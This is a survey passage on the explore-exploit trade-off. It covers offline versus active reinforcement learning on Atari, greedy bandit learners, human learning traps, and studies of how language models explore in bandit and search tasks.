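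Ostrovski and colleagues found that the passive network generally did much worse across 57 Atari games and several simpler control tasks, although the same data had been enough to teach the active network. After 100 million training steps, the two networks preferred different moves in more than 75% of situations, averaged over the games. Disagreement does not always hurt performance, and the passive network kept up in Pong, which has only three moves and often leaves time to recover from a bad one. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network also greatly overestimated the value of some moves, and the overestimates grew during training.

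Suppose moving left in some situation is worth 10 points and moving right is worth 4, but a network estimates moving right at 11. If the active network makes this error, it moves right, gets 4 points and corrects its estimate. If the passive network makes it, the error can persist, because the active network nearly always moves left and the data contain few moves to the right. When tested, the passive network then moves right every time.

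An active learner corrects overestimates by exploiting and underestimates by exploring. A greedy learner still corrects its overestimates, so it has an advantage over a batch learner, which can correct neither.

### Tests of three explanations

Ostrovski and colleagues then changed one part of the set-up at a time to find out why the passive network fails.

The first experiments examined bootstrapping, which can spread errors because a network learns from its own estimates. In one test, the passive network used the active network's estimates instead, so both networks trained towards the same targets. The overestimates disappeared, but the passive network still failed in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping makes the errors larger but does not cause the failure.

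The data mattered more. The gap between the active and passive networks' scores narrowed when the active network made more random moves and widened when it made fewer. As a check, Ostrovski and colleagues instead added randomness to the game, sometimes repeating the previous move in place of the chosen one. This made no substantial difference, since it adds no new choices to the data.

The remaining explanation is the way a network fills gaps. It does not store a separate value for each situation and move, and every adjustment to its weights also changes its estimates for moves that the data rarely contain. Several tests pointed to this:

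- When the passive network borrowed all but its last layer from the active network, and trained only that layer, it did as well as the active network.
- Wider networks had a smaller gap and deeper ones a larger gap.
- Extra training on the same data made the passive network worse, so it had not simply trained too little.
- When the passive network learned to copy the active network's estimates for every move, the gap shrank greatly and in some games closed. This is close to full feedback, since each situation now came with a value for the moves not taken.

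### A copied expert that gets worse

In another version, the passive network starts as an exact copy of a network that already plays well. The original stops learning but keeps playing, and the copy trains on that data. The copy's score fell rapidly in all but the easiest games, even though it started out playing well and trained on the games it would have played itself.

Ostrovski and colleagues suspected that the learning rule caused the failure, so they trained the copy only to predict the score that actually followed each move, which involves no bootstrapping. The copy learned to predict these scores accurately, but its play still collapsed. Choosing a move requires comparing estimates for different moves, and the copy's estimates were good for moves the expert made but poor for moves the expert avoided.

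The gap became much smaller when the passive network took 10% to 20% of its training data from its own games. The gap disappeared when half the data came from its own games.

These results are strong evidence about learners like the network tested, which had no penalty for uncertainty and nothing to keep it close to the recorded moves. Ostrovski and colleagues limit their conclusion about fixed data to learners without strong safeguards of this kind. They ran three to five copies of most Atari experiments and examined most of the explanations on only four games. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) applies the design to learners that build a model of their world. It adds a learner that has the active learner's whole record from the start, including the best games, to separate the effect of data order from the effect of choosing the actions.

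### The same games with a larger record

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2020), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reported that batch learners could play Atari games very well. They trained a DQN, a standard network that explores as it learns, on 60 games and recorded all its experience, about 50 million moves per game. They then trained new networks on this record alone. In the table, 100% is the score of the original DQN when fully trained, and 0% is the score of random play.

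| Network trained on the record | Median score | Games in which it beat the original DQN |
|---|---|---|
| The same DQN | 83.4% | 17 of 60 |
| DQN with a newer training procedure (Adam) | 111.9% | 41 of 60 |
| QR-DQN, which estimates the whole range of possible scores | 118.9% | 45 of 60 |
| REM, which trains random mixtures of many estimates | 123.8% | 49 of 60 |

The batch learners did more than imitate good play. When Agarwal and colleagues kept only the data from the first tenth of training, in which the original agent played much worse than it later did, QR-DQN and REM still beat the best player in the data on most of the games tested.

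The amount of data explains part of the contrast with the passive network. The networks of Agarwal and colleagues could draw on all 50 million moves at any time, while the passive network trained on the most recent million. Agarwal and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of the data from five games. With 10% of the data (about 5 million moves), QR-DQN and REM still roughly matched the original on most games. With 1% (about 500,000 moves), their scores fell sharply.

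Variety in the data also matters. The record of Agarwal and colleagues runs from a beginner's blunders to skilled play, so it contains many moves that an expert would avoid. Ostrovski and colleagues also found that variety helped. Their copied expert's play declined more slowly when it trained on a fixed million moves from many stages of learning than when it trained on an unlimited stream from a single expert. The stream added little coverage because it kept giving results for moves that already had plenty.

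Data do not explain everything, however. When Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive network a larger memory, its decline slowed but mostly did not stop. Only the first row of the table uses the same method for both learners, and there the batch learner did worse even with 50 million moves. The other rows compare newer methods with an older player. Better training procedures also help a network that plays for itself, as Ostrovski and colleagues found with Adam, so these rows mix the effect of the method with the effect of learning offline.

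Agarwal and colleagues also tested each network at regular intervals by letting it play, and reported its best performance. This matters because scores start to fall after too much training, and the only way to tell when to stop is to let the network play. They acknowledge that a true batch learner would have to choose the stopping point from the records. The experiment also relied on exploration, since the original DQN made random moves throughout its training and the batch learners trained on the records of that play.

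### Practice after offline training

A little practice repaired the passive network, but studies from 2025 and 2026 find that learners trained on old records and then allowed to practise often get worse before they get better. Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, tested many methods of this kind and found that they either lost performance early in practice or improved slowly, sometimes hardly at all. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to exploration that overrides what the learner had learned from the records. Their own method adds exploration gradually, as the learner's measured performance allows, and it reduced the early losses while still learning fast.

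Whether an experiment finds that practice helps can depend on how long the practice lasts. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) reports that practice with the IQL method lowered performance in most of its simulated robot tasks, contrary to earlier studies. When the study extended practice to one million steps in one task, a hopping robot, performance dropped sharply at first but ended higher than it started.

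*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how long the dip in performance lasts for a newer method. Across 24 runs, the median time to return to the starting level was 12,000 steps. Eighteen runs recovered within 20,000 steps and all of them within 38,000. In a running simulation, this method and two rivals had dips five to eight times as large when practising a new task as when practising the task in the records. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback, or limiting large changes early in practice. A 12,000-step dip uses only some computing time in a simulator, but it could be too long when the decisions affect patients or passengers.

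It's less clear what the learner should keep while it practises. On some tasks, methods that start from the trained policy and discard the old data do far better. On others, it's best to discard the trained policy and train a new network on a mix of old and new data. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes protecting whichever is stronger, the trained policy or the old data, judged by comparing the policy's average score with the average score in the data. Li and colleagues tested this rule on 63 combinations of task, dataset and offline method, with 10 runs each.

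| | Trained policy clearly better than the data | About equal | Data clearly better than the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the policy worked better | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No clear difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Keeping the data worked better | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 of the 63 cases and predicted a difference in the wrong direction in three. Always protecting the policy would have been right in 27. When policy and data were about equal, the rule predicted no difference, which was right in only two of eight cases.

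In 23 of the 63 cases (last column), offline training produced a policy clearly worse than the average behaviour in its own data, so copying a randomly chosen past game would have worked better.

Li and colleagues also split the best score a learner reaches into three parts: the stronger of the two starting points, the drop below it, and the rise from the lowest point. If the policy starts at 60, falls to 45 and peaks at 80, the parts are 60, −15 and 35. These add up to the best score by definition, so the split explains nothing by itself, but it shows that two methods with the same final score can lose very different amounts along the way.

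### Greedy learning on hundreds of datasets

The learners in the Atari experiments did not choose their own data. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2021) compared learners that did, including a greedy one, on more than 500 datasets.

Researchers built bandit problems out of ordinary classification data. Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 news articles, each marked with one of ten topics. The learner sees an article, which is the context, and names a topic, which is its action. It finds out only whether it was right. If it wrongly names "sport", it doesn't learn which of the other nine topics was correct. The researchers have all the answers, so they can score any choice an algorithm makes, which they could not do with the logs of a real website.

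Every learner predicted the loss or payoff of each action with a linear formula. One learner won against another when its average loss was lower by a statistically significant margin. Bietti and colleagues chose most settings on 200 datasets and compared the learners on 317 others. They also varied how the learner recorded outcomes, giving right and wrong answers losses of either −1 and 0 or 0 and 1, respectively.

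| Greedy learner against | Wins and losses, recorded as −1 and 0 | Wins and losses, recorded as 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| RegCB, which ranks actions optimistically | 6 and 16 | 5 and 67 |
| Cover-NU, which keeps several differing policies and picks among their choices | 39 and 30 | 34 and 49 |
| A version of Thompson sampling | 63 and 16 | 71 and 36 |
| Random exploration in 2% of rounds | 58 and 6 | 66 and 19 |

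With outcomes recorded as −1 and 0, the greedy learner almost tied with the best exploring learner. The two did not differ significantly on 295 of the 317 datasets, and the significance test was lenient enough that either could have won on up to about 16 datasets by luck. The greedy learner beat random exploration 58 times and lost to it six times. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the variety of the examples helped the greedy learner, as in the theorems on varied contexts.

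The second column shows that the way outcomes are recorded can affect the results, even when both ways contain the same information. The learner's estimates start near zero. If zero means "wrong", every action starts with a poor estimate, which is reasonable when most early answers are wrong. If zero means "right", every action looks good until the learner has tried it, so the greedy learner explores a little at first, but its early estimates are less accurate. The greedy learner did better with −1 and 0 on 132 datasets and worse on 42. A practitioner who picked the other convention would have judged greedy learning much more harshly.

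Tuning also changes the ranking. When Bietti and colleagues let every learner use its best settings on each dataset, Cover-NU performed best and the greedy learner lost to three of the four rivals in the table. The greedy learner gains less from tuning because it has fewer settings to adjust. A company that runs a learner once on live customers cannot try eighteen settings and keep the best, so the comparison with fixed settings is closer to its situation.

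The collection also leans towards problems that suit a greedy learner. Of the 516 datasets with a single correct label per example, 402 have only two possible labels, and varied contexts protect a greedy learner best when it has two actions to choose from. The result did not depend on the two-label datasets alone. On the 83 test datasets with at least three actions, the greedy learner had seven more losses than wins against RegCB and 18 more wins than losses against random exploration. The greedy learner did best on datasets where an ordinary classifier with full feedback makes few errors.

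Random exploration left better records for evaluating other policies, an advantage that its losses do not reflect. To estimate how a different policy would have done, an analyst can weight each recorded result by one divided by the learner's probability of choosing that action. This fails for actions the learner had no chance of choosing. Bietti and colleagues used each learner's records to estimate the loss of a policy that picks at random, whose true loss is known. Records from random exploration gave good estimates, especially on large datasets, while records from the greedy learner, RegCB and Cover-NU gave poor ones. A company that wants to test next year's ideas on this year's records therefore has a reason to explore even when exploring does not improve this year's results.

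### A seller who stops advertising

In the classification problems, the greedy learner takes some action on every example and sees a result. In *Learning to bid and bundle*, Mohammadi (2026) studies a problem in which one choice shuts off a source of information. A simulated online florist starts with 15 bouquets and sells them for $50 each over a season of 20 periods. In each period it bids for a search advertisement and sets a discount for customers who also buy a vase. It doesn't know how clicks respond to its bid or how much shoppers will pay. Some shoppers come without advertising, so the florist can keep selling if it bids nothing, but it then learns nothing about the effect of bidding.

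Mohammadi compared a greedy planner, which acts on its average estimate, with two forms of Thompson sampling. Both forms randomly draw one of 125 candidate markets, weighted by their current probabilities, and follow the best plan for the market drawn. One draws once per season and the other in every period. A fourth learner acts greedily except for random choices that become rarer over time. The table gives total regret in dollars, over 500 seasons in the first three columns and 1,000 in the last.

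| Learner | Strong market | Weak market | Average over markets | Pessimistic start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 11 | 349 | 74 | about 465,000 |
| Draws once per season | 37 | 681 | 109 | 23,210 |
| Draws every period | 25 | 91 | 34 | 2,004 |
| Random exploration | 722 | 1,736 | 888 | 2,552 |

In the strong market, the greedy planner did best, but it beat the best sampler by only $14, which is negligible next to the roughly $400,000 a fully informed florist would earn over the 500 seasons. The planner learned well because its own plan kept switching the bid on and off as stock and time ran down, and each switch was informative.

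In the last column, advertising is cheap and effective, but the learner starts out 98% sure that no bid it can afford will bring more clicks. The greedy planner never placed a bid in any of 200 runs, so its sales could not contradict that belief. It lost $465 per season, more than half of what a fully informed florist would earn.

The samplers escape because they sometimes act on the unlikely hypothesis that advertising works. With a 2% chance per draw, a learner that draws once per season needs 50 seasons on average before it bids. A learner that draws in each of 20 periods has a 1 − 0.98²⁰ chance of bidding each season, or about one third, so it needs about three seasons on average. The simulated averages were 50.9 and 2.9 seasons. By the same formula, a learner that draws every period must give at least 4.9% probability to markets in which advertising works to have a 95% chance of bidding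 within three seasons. A learner that draws once per season must give them at least 63%.

Mohammadi chose both the 98% and a true market that contradicted it. If advertising had not worked, the greedy planner would have been right not to bid, and the samplers would have paid for bids that brought nothing.

A good model of the market mattered more than the method of exploration. In the strong market, a version of Thompson sampling that treated 256 combinations of bid and discount as unrelated arms lost $63,190, over 5,000 times as much as the greedy planner, which used a model of the season.

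### What simulations leave out

Simulations can show why a learner fails, but not how often real learners face the conditions that cause the failure. Researchers choose the games, datasets and starting beliefs, and a different choice would change how often each algorithm wins.

A simulated learner also usually has a nearly correct description of its world. In the main tests, the candidate markets that Mohammadi's simulated florist considered included the true one. When the florist also had to learn how strongly low stock raises what shoppers will pay, and the true market was not among its candidates, it settled at 90% of the attainable revenue. Bietti and colleagues shuffled their datasets, so nothing changed over time, which they call a key limitation. They also left out delayed results and options that come and go.

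Mistakes in a simulator have no consequences outside it. A network can lose a million games of Breakout while it learns, and a simulated robot can fall over for 12,000 steps. Researchers can therefore run a learner many times and choose the settings that work best, as they did when they stopped offline training at the point where performance was best. A hospital would need another way to choose settings, because a learner's mistakes there could harm patients.

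Most simulated people also don't respond to the learner's experiments. Mohammadi tested the effect of such responses by letting some shoppers wait when the florist cut its discount below the recent level. The florist recorded waiting shoppers as lost sales, so it underestimated demand. With very patient shoppers, the greedy planner and both samplers fell to 69% of what a fully informed florist earns from shoppers who never wait. A florist that held one discount for the whole season gave shoppers no reason to wait and earned 94%.

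## Experiments with people and with language models

Unlike the simulated learners, people and language models don't choose by rules that programmers wrote, so researchers have to infer from their choices whether they explore and whether they do so at the right times.

### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain described a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and never again sat on any stove lid, hot or cold. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named a similar bias the *hot stove effect*. Anyone who repeats what has worked and drops what has not becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones.

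A diner has two restaurants to choose from. One serves a meal worth exactly 7 points out of 10 every night. The other's meals also average 7, but with a standard deviation of 2. She tries the variable restaurant once and goes back only if the meal scored above 7. A disappointing first meal scores 5.4 on average, and since she doesn't return, her estimate stays there. After a good first meal, which scores 8.6 on average, she returns, and an ordinary second meal lowers her estimate to about 7.8. Averaged over both cases, she rates the restaurant 6.6, although she has drawn a fair conclusion from every meal. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that this kind of learning corrects overestimates but not underestimates.

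If she returns to the variable restaurant only while its average stays above 7, she is certain to give it up eventually, because her running total of good and bad surprises moves at random and sooner or later turns negative. An observer who then sees her at the steady restaurant every week might conclude that she dislikes risk. Denrell and March argue that ordinary learning can produce the same habit without any dislike of risk, in organisations as well as in individuals. Denrell extends the theory to people who choose an option less often after bad results without giving it up completely.

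Denrell and March also found that people who adapt slowly, imprecisely or with an unreliable memory have less of this bias. A forgetful diner gives the variable restaurant another chance, but she also gives more chances to restaurants that really are bad.

### Learning traps

A bad early experience does more damage when people generalise from it. Rich and Gureckis (2018) demonstrated this with a game about bees in *The limits of learning*. In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) describe the game, which they repeated with 215 American adults online. A bee appears on the screen, and the player either harvests its honey or avoids the bee. The 16 kinds of bee differ in four features with two possible values each, such as two or six legs and a spotted or striped body. Only two of the features determine whether a bee is dangerous. For example, harvesting from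 a six-legged striped bee might lose the player 3 points, while harvesting from any other bee earns 1 point.

| Player's rule | Bees harvested, out of 16 kinds | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest every bee | 12 friendly, 4 dangerous | 0 |
| Avoid all six-legged bees | 8 friendly | 8 |
| Avoid only six-legged striped bees | 12 friendly | 12 |

A player who loses points on a few six-legged bees may conclude that six legs mean danger. From then on she harvests only two-legged bees. These are all friendly, so every result fits her rule, which makes it a decoy like the shop owner's false demand line. She never learns that six-legged spotted bees are harmless, and she gives up a third of the attainable points.

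Fewer than a quarter of Rich and Gureckis's players learned the two-feature rule when they saw results only for the bees they harvested. Most settled on a one-feature rule. When the game also revealed what each avoided bee would have done, most players learned the two-feature rule. Rich and Gureckis tried several changes that they expected to help, but people kept settling on one-feature rules.

Players would have lost few points by escaping the one-feature rule. In the repeat by Li and colleagues, they saw 128 bees in eight blocks of 16. A player who harvested every six-legged bee for one block would lose 8 points on them. The two-feature rule earns 4 more points per block than the one-feature rule, so she would recover the loss in two blocks. Even so, 39.1% of the players in the original version of the game used a one-feature rule in the final test. Seeing every result roughly tripled the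 odds that a player used the two-feature rule rather than a one-feature rule during learning, and quadrupled them in the test. FORRT's replication database entry *The limits of learning* lists another successful repeat, with an effect of 0.46 standard deviations compared with 0.60 in the original.

Li and colleagues also reversed the payoffs, so that 4 of the 16 kinds earned 3 points and the other 12 cost 1 point. Players who saw results only for the bees they harvested now did much better. Their odds of using the two-feature rule rather than a one-feature rule in the test were about eight times as high (plausible range 3 to 24). Li and colleagues explain this by people's greater attention to losses. But the new payoffs also make errors easier to notice. A player who harvests every six-legged bee now loses points on half of them, so she can see from her own results that her rule is wrong.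 That should help her abandon it even if losses attract no special attention.

Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025), in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, let players caught in a learning trap watch a partner who used the best rule. A significant number escaped, but most stayed trapped. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that preschoolers and early school-aged children explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap, and also learned the task's true structure better.

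### Choices left to make

Adults explore when they can see what they lack information about. *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (Wilson et al., 2014) tested this with the *horizon task*. A player chooses between two slot machines whose average payoffs stay fixed throughout a game. The experimenters dictate the first four choices, and the player then has either one free choice or six. New information is useless to a player with only one choice left, so researchers measure exploration by how much people's first free choice changes when they have six choices instead of one.

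The dictated choices let researchers distinguish two kinds of exploration. In some games, the player sees one payoff from one machine and three from the other. If she picks the less-known machine more often when she has six choices left, she is seeking information, which is called *directed exploration*. In other games, she sees two payoffs from each machine, so neither offers more information. If she picks the machine with the lower average more often when she has six choices left, her choices have become noisier, which is called *random exploration*.

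*Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* describes a version of the task in which payoffs vary around each machine's average with a standard deviation of 8 points. Suppose a player has six choices left, has seen one payoff from the less-known machine, and had no idea beforehand what the machines might pay. She should try the less-known machine if it trails by less than about 4 points. At a gap of 4 points, trying it gives up 4 points now, but the extra result raises the expected payoff of each of the next five choices by about 0.8 points, or 4 points in total, because the machine sometimes turns out to be better.

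People explore more on both measures when they have more choices left, as they should. In *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration*, a later study with the same task, players with six choices left were more willing to pick the less-known machine, even when that meant giving up some reward, and their choices were less predictable. *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* reported that, in a related task, players with more choices left picked the option with the highest average less often, with an effect size of 0.80 on a scale that goes up to 1.

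Directed and random exploration also seem to have different causes. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain affected directed exploration but not random exploration.

In the horizon task, players can see that one machine has fewer results than the other. In the bee game, a trapped player's rule fits everything she sees, so she has no sign that she is missing information.

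### Language models in a conversation

Developers train a language model largely on existing text and then fix its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model can still adapt during a conversation, because each reply depends on everything that came before. To solve a new problem by trial and error, it has to choose what to try, as a person does.

In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested language models on bandit problems described in words. According to *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the models tended to be short-sighted and greedy, although GPT-4 did better with certain prompts. Replacing the raw list of results with a summary of each arm's number of tries and average payoff also helped. Krishnamurthy and colleagues counted *suffix failures*, runs in which the learner never chooses the best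 arm again after a certain round. Average regret over a short run can hide such failures.

A small change in the instructions can greatly affect how well a language model performs. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5, all from 2022 to 2024. They told the models to maximise their reward either "by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success" or by finding out which arm that was. With the first wording, models often committed early to a worse arm. With the second, regret was much lower, and GPT-4 matched UCB and Thompson sampling when two arms differed by at least 0.4 in success rate, but fell behind when they differed by 0.2.

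### Search problems with traps

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, tested newer models on three search problems in January 2026. A model gets a fixed number of queries, and only its best result counts. A query that turns up nothing therefore only uses up one of those queries, so a model loses less by exploring than it would in a bandit.

- *Hill.* The model names a number between 0 and 10 and gets the height of a hidden curve at that point. The curve has one narrow peak of 20 and seven other hills no higher than 5.
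- *Tree.* The model explores a tree of 772 nodes, starting from the root. Three of the six entrances lead to branches where rewards rise quickly and then stall. The other three lead to branches that start low but climb steadily to the highest rewards.
- *Switches.* The model sets 15 switches to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition that requires the right setting of four switches, and getting only three of them right earns nothing.

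On the switches task, a random setting has a 1 in 16 chance of meeting the repeated condition, so 48 random settings would meet it at least once about 95% of the time. A model that never meets it can score at most one third.

JafariRaviz and colleagues compared the models with programs a few lines long. The program for the hill task spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range and uses the rest near the best point it has found. The program for the tree task picks the next node at random but favours nodes whose parent had a high reward. With 36 queries on the tree, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 0.58 of the possible maximum, while the program scored 0.94. With 60 queries, GPT-5 scored 0.77.

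The table gives average scores for 48 queries, used either in one run or in four separate runs of 12, where only the best of the four counts.

| Player | Hill, one run | Hill, four runs | Tree, one run | Tree, four runs | Switches, one run | Switches, four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
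| GPT-5 (2025) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Short program | 0.97 | – | 0.96 | – | 0.84 | – |

JafariRaviz and colleagues examined failed runs of the smallest of these models, Qwen2.5-7B. On the hill task, it tried six points across the range and then spent the other 42 queries near the hills it had already found. On the tree, once it entered a branch, it followed that branch all the way down, whether or not the rewards were good.

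The GPT-5 scores probably understate what the model can do, because JafariRaviz and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, so it wrote very little working before each choice. But more reasoning did not reliably help the smaller models. With 36 queries on the tree, GPT-5 mini scored 0.67 with minimal reasoning and 0.53 with a medium amount. The programs had an advantage because the people who wrote them also built the traps. Their scores show that the tasks require little sophistication, but they don't show that the programs would do well elsewhere. Qwen3-4B scored 0.95 on the tree with 60 queries, although it was one of the smallest models tested.

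One long run could make the same queries as the four short ones, so the best possible long run does at least as well. The gains on the tree therefore come from how the models use their queries. If a model commits to a branch early, a longer run mostly takes it further down that branch, whereas a new run gives it another chance to pick a good one. Suppose a full run succeeds 30% of the time and a half-length run 20%. Two half-length runs then succeed at least once in 1 − 0.8² = 36% of cases. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove, for a simple formula relating success to length, that splitting helps only when success is unlikely enough. This fits GPT-5's results on the switches task, where it already did fairly well and four runs were no better than one.

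Summaries also helped Qwen2.5-7B, the only model JafariRaviz and colleagues tested them on. At regular intervals, the researchers replaced the conversation so far with a summary of the results. With six summaries, the model's score on the hill task rose from 0.33 to 0.62. The summaries contained no new results, but they identified unsearched gaps in the range and included a question about whether the model was stuck near a local peak. Some of the gain may therefore come from the hint to explore rather than the shorter record.

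Language models show signs of the same weakness in tasks closer to everyday use. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, had models carry out errands in text-based games and then asked them about the rooms and objects. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, completed 69% of the errands but answered only 50% of the questions correctly. It did worst, at 36%, on questions that a player can answer only by trying something, such as whether a box is locked. Liu and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to a lack of exploration beyond what the errands required. This is weaker evidence than the search problems provide, because the errands gave the models no reward for looking around.

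### Training that makes models greedier

Chen and colleagues tested whether training on bandit problems can teach a language model to explore. They used two small models from 2024, the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. One method trained the model on worked examples that calculated the scores of a UCB rule step by step. Another rewarded the model whenever its choice matched the rule's choice. A third used the arms' payoffs as the reward. Training games lasted 50 rounds.

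Chen and colleagues then tested each version on 64 new problems of 300 rounds. Each problem had five arms, whose average payoffs were drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Individual payoffs varied around each arm's average with the same standard deviation. The table gives results for the larger model.

| Player | Average payoff | Rounds on the best arm | Runs that never chose the best arm after round 50 |
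|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.79 | 63% | 0 of 64 |
| Model trained on payoffs | 1.01 | 80% | 1 of 64 |
| Model trained on worked examples | 1.05 | 81% | 4 of 64 |
| Model trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 5 of 64 |
| UCB rule | 1.04 | 81% | 2 of 64 |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 72% | 16 of 64 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 79% | 0 of 64 |

Every kind of training raised the average payoff a great deal, and the model trained to match UCB chose the best arm more often than UCB did. But some trained models gave up on the best arm early, which the untrained model never did. A difference of five runs in 64 could partly be luck, but Chen and colleagues also found that the trained models' results fall into two groups, with the best arm chosen either almost always or very rarely, which is typical of a greedy learner.

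The written reasoning of the model trained to match UCB suggests a cause. In 98% of cases it mentioned the formula

average payoff + C · √(ln(n + 1) / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried the arm and C is a constant. The UCB rule has ln t, which rises with every round, in place of ln(n + 1). After three tries, with C = 0.5 as in Chen and colleagues' rule, the UCB bonus is 0.57 in round 50 and 0.69 in round 300. The model's bonus stays at 0.34 until it tries the arm again, which may never happen. This is the fixed-interval mistake that Banihashem and colleagues proved leads to permanent failure with positive probability.

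The reward for matching UCB encouraged this, because UCB chose the arm with the highest average in 95% of rounds in these tests. A model that always picks the arm with the highest average therefore collects most of that reward without learning when to explore. This lowers its total payoff only slightly over 300 rounds, but would lower it far more in a much longer game.

The model trained on worked examples with payoffs of only 0 and 1 made arithmetic mistakes on problems with negative payoffs and sometimes ignored its own calculations. The model rewarded for matching UCB did better on unfamiliar kinds of payoff.

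### Misleading names

UCB ignores an arm's name, but a language model responds to it. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested whether names can stop a model from exploring, using three models from 2025 and 2026: Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In the main tests, three arms gave fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25 points, so trying each once was enough to find the best. The names were either helpful, with the most attractive name on the best arm, or misleading, with the names of the best and worst arms swapped.

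The table gives regret in a version where the model recommends clothes to a customer. A regret of 0 means the model chose the best arm in every round, and a regret of 1 means it always chose the worst. UCB1, which ignores names, had a regret of 0.15.

| Names of the arms | Qwen3: helpful / misleading | OLMo: helpful / misleading | Gemini: helpful / misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Highest", "Intermediate", "Lowest" | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
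| Kinds of clothing | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.56 |
| Adjectives such as "phenomenal" or "repulsive" | 0.10 / 0.34 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

When the worst arm was named "Highest", OLMo chose it in essentially every round of all ten runs. Gemini, the newest of the three, nearly always tried every arm, except when the arms were kinds of clothing, whose names carried information about the customer's needs. Austin and colleagues suggest that the other versions were too easy for Gemini, and that it may rely more on names as tasks get harder. They ran only ten games per condition and caution against firm statistical conclusions, but the gaps for Qwen3 and OLMo are very large.

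Austin and colleagues treat any influence of names as a departure from good decision-making. That seems too strict, because names usually carry information, and a shop assistant who ignored the word "raincoat" would do badly in a wet climate. The name is a good reason to try an arm first. The models went wrong by not trying the other two, so they could accept a payoff of 25 without ever seeing 75. Trying both would have taken at most two rounds.

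The models also explored much more when all the arms paid negative amounts, with −25 as the best, even though the differences between the arms were the same. Austin and colleagues also forced the first choice, varied its payoff between −2 and 2, and recorded how often the model switched. Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to switch when the payoff was below zero. Gemini did so only with the kinds of clothing. Any learner that expects an untried arm to pay about zero would behave this way, including the greedy learner that Bietti and colleagues tested with two ways of recording the same outcomes.

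Exploration increased slightly when the prompt included a warning that names may mislead, and much more with an added instruction to explore. Both changes usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful. The right prompt therefore depends on whether the names are reliable, which the person writing it may not know.

### People and models in the same game

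In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (February 2026), Guiomar, Torre and colleagues gave people and models the same problem. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time, and the others do so 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, with up to three of them blocked in each round, and then names the biased button. They recruited 50 people for a one-hour competition, and 46 of them completed 100 games each. Each model played at least 1,400 games.

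Presses earn nothing in this game, so there is no trade-off between payoff and information. The advantage of the design is that it separates two skills, choosing informative presses and drawing the right conclusion from them. Guiomar and colleagues calculated the following:

- *Sampling loss* is the drop in success, compared with an ideal player, when an ideal judge has to decide from the presses that the person or model chose.
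- *Inference loss* is the further drop when the person or model draws the conclusion itself.

The ideal player names the right button in 67.8% of games, and guessing succeeds in 25%. People succeeded in about 61%, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini with extended reasoning, which wrote out its working at length before each answer.

| | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
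| Models with extended reasoning, average | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

People chose their presses almost perfectly but made mistakes in weighing the results, while the models did the reverse. Every model had a higher sampling loss than people, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one condition. Extended reasoning reduced the models' inference loss by 10.9 points on average but their sampling loss by only 3.0. Part of the models' sampling loss came from attempts to press blocked buttons, which the version for people did not allow. Reasoning still reduced inference loss more than sampling loss when Guiomar and colleagues excluded games with such attempts.

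The best strategy in this game is to press the available button that is most likely to be the biased one. Each button starts with a 25% chance. A red light raises the pressed button's chance to 37.5%, while a green light lowers it to about 6%, so pressing a button that has already shown red is a strong test of the leading guess. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 largely ignored the results of earlier presses when choosing buttons, and after 15 rounds the ideal judge gave its final choice only about a 52% chance of being correct. With extended reasoning, the figure was 80%.

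GPT-5 followed up its leads too little here, whereas in the search problems models stayed too long with what they had found. A general instruction to explore more would help in the search problems but probably not here.

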